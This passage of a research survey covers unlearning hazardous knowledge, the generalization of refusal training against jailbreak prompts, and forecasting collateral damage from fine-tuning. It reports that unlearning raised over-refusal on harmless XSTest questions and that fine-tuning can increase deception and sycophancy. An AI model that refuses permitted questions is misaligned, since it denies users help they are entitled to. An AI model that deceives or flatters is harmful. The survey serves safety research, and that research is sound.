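|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 25.0 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 1.0 |
| With handwritten tricks | 67.8 → 0.8 | 74.2 → 1.7 |
| With prompts refined by another model | 80.0 → 15.0 | 73.0 → 26.0 |

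*Share of requests that produced a harmful answer, in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Training only on refusals generalized much less. Llama trained this way still gave harmful answers to 54.3% of the unseen requests when they used handwritten tricks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities among the harmful answers. Tricks change how the model represents a question, but its internal representations of the harmful answers remain similar, and many of the answers share steps or opening phrases.

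The effect that spread may be mostly a reluctance to comply. After unlearning, the model gave a very low probability to ordinary openings such as "Here's a plan" when the request was harmful, but still began answers to harmless questions in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 100 harmless questions that drew on related knowledge. For example, one unlearned answer recommended a VPN to hide illegal downloads, and the matching question was about the legal uses of VPNs. Llama still answered 97% of the 100 questions in detail, and Mistral answered 99%. Scores on MMLU fell by less than a point.

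However, the method made both models refuse more often on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, and Mistral's from 2.8% to 7.2%. An intervention can therefore affect a model's knowledge and its willingness to answer very differently, and the first test alone would have made this one look almost harmless. Another method, Circuit Breaker, protected Llama nearly as well and raised its refusal rate only to 5.2%, so such a large increase was not inevitable.

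When Zhang and colleagues applied RMU to harmful answers on many subjects, Llama's harmful responses to unseen requests with handwritten tricks fell from 67.8% to 0.5%. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, however, harmful answers about chemistry and physics hardly changed after RMU had removed hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The models and tests differ, but the forget sets probably explain the contrast. RMU's effect seems to spread to material that shares whatever the forget-set examples have in common, which is harmfulness for harmful answers on many subjects and biology for papers on pathogens.

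It spreads less well to harms that do not depend on particular knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found more failures with requests for persuasive misinformation, with subtle discrimination, and with requests whose harmfulness depends on context.

### Keeping the knowledge out, or restricting access

Li and colleagues found that further training could restore the computer security knowledge that their method had removed, so such unlearning gives little protection once the weights are public. Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining gives more durable protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated capabilities.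 But the models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

The harm that filtering training data does to other capabilities depends on how much a developer removes. When Shilov and colleagues removed all biology articles as a comparison for Selective Gradient Masking, the model also got worse at adjacent subjects such as medicine, though masking needed slightly more compute than filtering. Filtering only text about threats should do less harm to neighbouring subjects, but preserving "unrelated capabilities" is easier than preserving closely related ones. RMU, for example, did its worst damage in virology.

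A developer can also keep the capability and control who uses it. Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. Anthropic now does something similar without unlearning. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This approach avoids damaging the model's knowledge of virology to prevent misuse, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, and ordinary users may still be refused when they ask harmless questions.

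## Can the damage be predicted before a model is changed?

Developers can predict part of the damage. The most dependable forecasts identify answers that tend to get worse regardless of the change, but no method can yet rule out damage to most of what a model knows. How early developers can make a forecast depends on the information it requires.

| Information needed | What the developer does with it | When the forecast is ready |
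|---|---|---|
| Only the original model and the data | Compares the texts, representations or gradients of two capabilities | Before any training |
| Records of earlier interventions | Looks for patterns in which scores fell after which changes | Before training, once the records exist |
| A trial run | Measures how the model responds to some or all of the planned training | Before the final intervention |
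| The finished model | Compares it with the original | After the intervention |

*Kinds of predictor, by what they need.*

GradSim needs only the original model, but it predicted wanted ripple effects and not collateral damage. Shah and colleagues trained a classifier on graph measures, but training it required records from models that had already unlearned something.

### Records of 85 fine-tuning runs

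Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, built an interference matrix with a column for each document. They fine-tuned OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on one of 85 tasks at a time, from translation to judging the sentiment of reviews. After each run, they measured how far the loss had risen on each of 141,876 documents from OLMo's pretraining corpus, which gave about 12 million cells for each model.

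To see how simple the pattern was, they approximated the damage that task $i$ did to document $j$ as

$$z_{ij}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{r}s_{ik}\,f_{jk}.$$

With $r=1$, each task has one strength $s$, each document has one fragility $f$, and the damage is their product. This formula explained more than half of the variation. With three numbers for each task and three for each document, it explained at least about 69%.

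Even the one-factor form allows training on one capability to damage another more than the reverse. Suppose capability A has strength 3 and fragility 1, while B has strength 1 and fragility 2. Training on A then damages B by 3 × 2 = 6, and training on B damages A by 1 × 1 = 1, even though the formula has no term specific to the pair. The capability with the higher ratio of strength to fragility always does the greater damage, so one factor would rank all capabilities in a single order. It could not explain a cycle in which A harms B more than B harms A, B harms C more than C harms B, and C harms A more than A harms C.

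The OLMo matrix cannot be used to test this because its rows are tasks and its columns are documents, so it has no mirrored cells. A task's strength may also just reflect how far training on it moved the parameters.

The other factors capture damage that depends on the combination of task and document. In the smaller model, one factor grouped tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and training on these tasks tended to damage the same documents. In the larger model, pages from the programming site Stack Overflow were damaged less after training on summarisation and more after training on some paraphrasing tasks. Most factors matched no particular kind of document.

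Similarity between task and document did not explain the pattern either. In the smaller model, the correlation with damage was −0.05 for similarity in vocabulary, 0.02 for representations and 0.06 for gradients. Jin and Ren also tried the first-order estimate of the damage, which is the dot product of each document's gradient with the actual change in the weights. Its correlation was −0.003, even though it uses the finished model. Pretraining may have already brought the average gradient on such text close to zero, so that more of the damage comes from curvature. The researchers also compressed the gradients by random projection, which adds some noise.

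### Filling in the row for a new task

For a new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 examples and estimated the rest from the records, much as a streaming service uses a few ratings to predict what else a viewer will like. In one test, they predicted which of an instruction-tuned OLMo model's correct answers would become wrong. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of actual changes that the method predicted. Random guessing scored 6.4 out of 100, because few answers changed.

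| Predictor | New tasks from familiar collections | New tasks from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Task effect plus example effect | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Most similar earlier tasks | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Matrix factorisation | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| Trained comparison of the texts | 55.5 | 43.0 |

*F1 scores from Jin and Ren.*

The predictor in the top row adds one number for the task to one for the example, so it doesn't account for how the two are related. It came within 2.4 points of the best method, so most of the success comes from knowing which answers are likely to be damaged whatever the new task is. This fits the grid of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, in which the tested capability mattered more than the one trained on. When the new tasks came from other collections, every score fell to about 43 or 44, and matrix factorisation was no longer ahead.

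The first three methods need the 30 measurements from a changed model, so they are not strictly forecasts. A developer can fine-tune once, take the measurements, and fine-tune again while rehearsing the documents most at risk. To use less compute, the developer can take the measurements after the first 10% of the training steps. The trained comparison of texts needs no measurements from the new run, and it did almost as well.

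In most of the tests, rehearsing the documents at risk reduced forgetting of other pretraining documents more than rehearsing random ones did. But it did not preserve a skill that the documents did not represent. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on four held-out tasks lowered its average instruction-following score from 39.9 to 21.0, and with targeted rehearsal the score still fell to 21.1.

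The pattern also seems to be more complicated in more capable models. On a smaller set of 19 tasks, three factors explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in the newer OLMo 2. Jin and Ren suspect that broad knowledge makes the pattern harder to summarise. In a toy experiment, they trained small networks on rotated digits and then fine-tuned them on new rotations. One factor explained more than 80% of the variation when the new rotations lay outside the original range, but about half when they lay inside it. Current models contain far more knowledge than any of these, so a few factors may explain less of the variation in them.

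### Forecasting the damage from unlearning

*PreUnlearn* uses records of unlearning instead of fine-tuning, and here similarity between texts predicts the damage much better. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They made two models unlearn one set at a time and measured the effect on all the other sets.

After gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same subject, and 2.4 times on other subjects. Loss rose roughly half as much on other subjects as on the forget set. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

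The forecast is for the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{rise in loss on the tested text}}{\text{rise in loss on the forget set}},$$

so it already allows for how strong the unlearning was. The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of text and nothing from inside the model. For gradient ascent on Llama, it explained 75% to 82% of the variation when the researchers left out each of nine subjects in turn, depending on the type of regression. On a tenth subject, which they had kept aside for a final test, it explained 57% to 71%.

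The most useful features compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their average embeddings or the ratio of their lengths. The distance is the same in both directions, but the ratio inverts when the sets are swapped, so a predictor that uses it could learn which direction is worse. The grid of 100 forget sets can be used to test this because it includes results for pairs of sets in both directions.

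Similarity predicts damage here but not in fine-tuning, perhaps because gradient ascent reverses the sign of the first-order term. Suppose that fine-tuning on a task lowers the loss on a similar document by 0.04 through their shared gradient, while curvature raises it by 0.05. A dissimilar document has no shared gradient with the task, and curvature raises its loss by 0.01. Both losses rise by 0.01, so similarity doesn't predict the damage. Gradient ascent reverses the effect of the shared gradient but not that of curvature, so the loss rises by 0.09 on the similar document and still by 0.01 on the dissimilar one. In the linear case that Dolgova and Stich solved, the damage from gradient ascent also grows with the overlap.

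The comparisons differ in other ways. *PreUnlearn* averages over sets of passages, and some of the sets it tests share a subject with the forget set. Jin and Ren correlated individual documents with tasks, and a random web page has little in common with most of the tasks. They also computed the correlations across all tasks and documents at once, so differences in strength and fragility could hide a modest effect of similarity. To find out which reason matters most, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on a text, make another copy unlearn it, and compare the damage each change does to the same set of documents.

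### How hard a target will be to remove

Some forecasts concern the target itself. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* bases its forecast on circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular answer. To find it, Jiali Cheng and colleagues estimate how much the answer would change if a connection carried a different signal. They then compare the circuit with two reference circuits, one from examples that are easy to unlearn and one from hard examples:

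$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

Here $s_E$ is the similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ is the similarity to the hard one. An example with $s_E = 0.9$ and $s_H = 0.6$ scores 0.2, near the easy end of the scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers used the score to pick forget sets from TOFU, a collection of facts about fictional authors, and ran four unlearning methods on them with unchanged settings.

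| Forget set | Success of unlearning | Retained facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

*Average scores over four methods, from Jiali Cheng and colleagues. Higher is better in every column.*

The score clearly separates targets that are easy to remove from those that are hard. The difference in collateral damage between the two sets is much smaller, at 3.7 points on retained facts. But the models had forgotten less of the hard set, so the difference in damage would probably be larger if they had forgotten the same amount of both.

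This method needs more than the original model, because the researchers had to run trial unlearning to see which examples survived before they could build the reference circuits. They repeated the trials five times. Finding circuits also takes too much computation to do for a whole retain set. Another measure, based on how much a fact's probability changes when the parameters change slightly, had a correlation of −0.27 with the circuit score, so a developer's list of hard facts would depend heavily on which measure they used.

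### Forecasting a loss of safety from the training data

A developer may also want to know whether new training data will make a model less safe. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, studied such forecasts with 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. They judged each forecast by whether the fine-tuned model chose the bad option more often on multiple-choice questions.

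In their method, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple regression combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour increased in earlier runs and how often the original model already chose the bad option. The researchers fitted the regression on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets, where it reached an AUC of 0.801.

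Frontier models scored only 0.48 to 0.65 when they forecast without the four numbers. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.785 when given those numbers, though its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore comes from the inputs, which include a record of earlier runs.

The forecasts cover multiple-choice behaviour after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues also used them to remove risky examples from ordinary chat data. This often reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions, but its benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

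### What trial runs can guarantee

Su and Zhang asked the more precise question of whether a particular fact would survive a particular kind of training run. They taught models invented facts, chose 64 to protect, and then trained on 128 new facts with LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent, usually for 40 steps. In other experiments, the protected facts were true ones the model already knew, and the training data contained false statements about other subjects. Every ten steps, they checked each protected fact's margin and counted the fact as forgotten if its margin had fallen below zero.

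Researchers made one reference run, then replayed it many times with the same training examples in the same order. In each replay, they nudged the parameters at one step, along one of eight directions, and recorded how the later margins changed. They used these measurements to build a first-order model of each fact's response. In six models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, its predictions for new nudges correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998.

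This accuracy did not carry over to forecasts of what would happen during training. The researchers registered five such forecasts in advance, and all five failed:

- The predicted probabilities of forgetting were wrong by 0.060 on average, just above the allowed 0.05, and every error was a false alarm.
- Changing the direction of added noise should have changed the forgetting rate by 14.5 percentage points, but the measured difference was 3.2.
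- A statistic meant to show which facts the model would predict badly had a correlation of 0.639 in the original data and 0.075 on new facts.
- Two models with identical margins should have had the same future, but their later margins differed.
- A summary of the gradients predicted how far two runs would drift apart, but not in which direction.

A likely reason is how far the parameters moved. In a 40-step run on the smallest model, the noise moved them about ten times as far as the largest nudge the researchers had validated.

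Su and Zhang therefore looked for an upper limit on the probability that a fact is forgotten at any check. It depends mainly on two quantities. The distance $a$ is the fact's smallest margin during the reference run, minus a small allowance. The coefficient change $R$ measures how much the fact's responses to nudges change in the course of the run, converted into units of margin. For facts with $R<a$, the complete bound is

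$$P(\text{forgotten})\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\big(V+c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right),$$

where $V$ is the estimated variance from the random order of the training examples and $c$ is the most that a single step can contribute. The simplified bound sets $R$ to zero. Both certify a fact if the limit is below 5%.

Suppose $a=0.8$, $V=0.02$ and $c=0.05$. The simplified bound is then below 0.01%. The complete bound is 1.2% if $R$ is 0.3, which is still low enough to certify the fact, but 42% if $R$ is 0.6, which is too high.

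The proof of the complete bound covers only the first-order model, so the researchers tested the bound on real training runs. They used 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, and did 32 new runs in almost every condition.

| Rule | Facts certified | Conditions with a violation | Certified facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound | 81.0% | 14 | 344 of 118,928 cases |
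| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 of 34,256 cases |

*Results from Su and Zhang. The percentages are of facts that survived the reference run, and a case is one certified fact in one test run.*

A certified fact violates a bound when it is forgotten significantly more often than its limit allows. All 34 facts that violated the simplified bound had an $R$ at least as large as $a$, a case the complete bound excludes. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing some of the results. In two confirmatory studies with 43 new conditions, the complete bound held every time. The simplified bound failed on only three facts in those studies, so most of the evidence about where it fails comes from the earlier data.

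The complete bound is reliable, but it leaves most facts uncertified, including many that survived every run. It certified only 3% of the true facts in the smallest Qwen model and 10% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These figures matter more than the overall rate of 23.8% for a developer who wants to protect real knowledge.

The measurements also take as much compute as about 38 ordinary runs when a run has 40 steps, and about 68 when it has 80. If that trend continued, measurements for a 1,000-step run would take as much compute as roughly 800 runs. By comparison, if a fact survives all of 59 test runs, we can be 95% confident that the risk of losing it is below 5%. The bounds are worth computing only when the same short update will run many times, for example to adapt one model for many users.

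They also apply to only one starting model. When only the seed changed, the number of times Qwen's protected facts were forgotten ranged from 0 to 233. Su and Zhang tested only stochastic gradient descent with LoRA for 40 to 80 steps, not Adam or full fine-tuning.

### Finding side effects afterwards

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) detects side effects in a model that has already been changed, although its subtitle refers to predicting them. The method runs the original and the changed model on about 200 million tokens of general text. A small network called a crosscoder learns a common list of features from the internal activations of both models. The researchers then measure which features have become stronger or weaker, and a language model describes those features. The method needs neither the training data nor a test for each capability.

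After RMU had removed hazardous knowledge from three models, MNEME was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying the MMLU subjects on which their performance had declined. Random guessing was 47% accurate. When a model had been trained on insecure code, which can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, MNEME's accuracy on a harder set of subjects was 92.2%, but it found only 63% of the subjects on which performance had declined.

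MNEME's scores for detecting harmful behaviour are harder to interpret. In three such tests, precision was 100% and accuracy equalled the share of positives found, which implies that the tests contained no negatives. A method that flagged everything would have scored 100%, while MNEME scored between 68% and 93%.

Running an existing benchmark on the changed model is simpler than comparing the two models, so comparison is most useful for changes that nobody thought to test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the two models' written outputs rather than their activations. The differences it lists include more blanks left in answers, more contradictions and more unsupported numbers.

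### A check before a safety intervention

For a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model before releasing its weights, the simplest good way to predict the damage is to run the unlearning on a copy and test it. Unlearning takes little compute compared with pretraining, and a full trial captures the effects of curvature, the optimiser and other factors that the first-order models leave out. Forecasts from records save effort when there are dozens of possible forget sets, and they are also useful when the developer would rather not create a dangerous model at all.

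The choice of tests matters as much as the trial. Virology and medicine would be among the subjects closest to the forget set, and each needs its own test, because an average over MMLU would hide a loss like the one Li and colleagues found in virology. The developer should also record each fact's margin during the trial. In five of six conditions, Su and Zhang found that a fact's smallest margin on a single trial run ranked the risk of forgetting better than the simplified bound did.

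Results from earlier interventions would show which test scores fall easily. A developer without such records could use the random-noise control, although none of these studies tested whether noise ranks the tests in the same order. The noise would have to be fairly large, because when Su and Zhang made small changes in random directions, the margins changed by less than the numerical error of the computation.

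If the developer plans to rehearse some knowledge during the intervention, the list of what will be rehearsed helps predict the damage. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, 24 of the 43 pairs that the model already knew went wrong during fine-tuning, and rehearsed pairs were much less likely to go wrong than the others.

Such a check would still miss damage to any capability that has no test, and comparing the two models afterwards would find only some of that damage. Records from one method may give wrong predictions for another. In *PreUnlearn*, for example, gradient ascent did far more damage than the other two methods. None of the forecasting studies covers reinforcement learning, which developers also use for safety training.

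The check would also cover only one direction. To learn whether later training on medicine would restore some of the virology knowledge, the developer would have to fine-tune the unlearned copy on medicine and test it on virology again. No study has tested whether it is possible to predict which of two capabilities will harm the other more.
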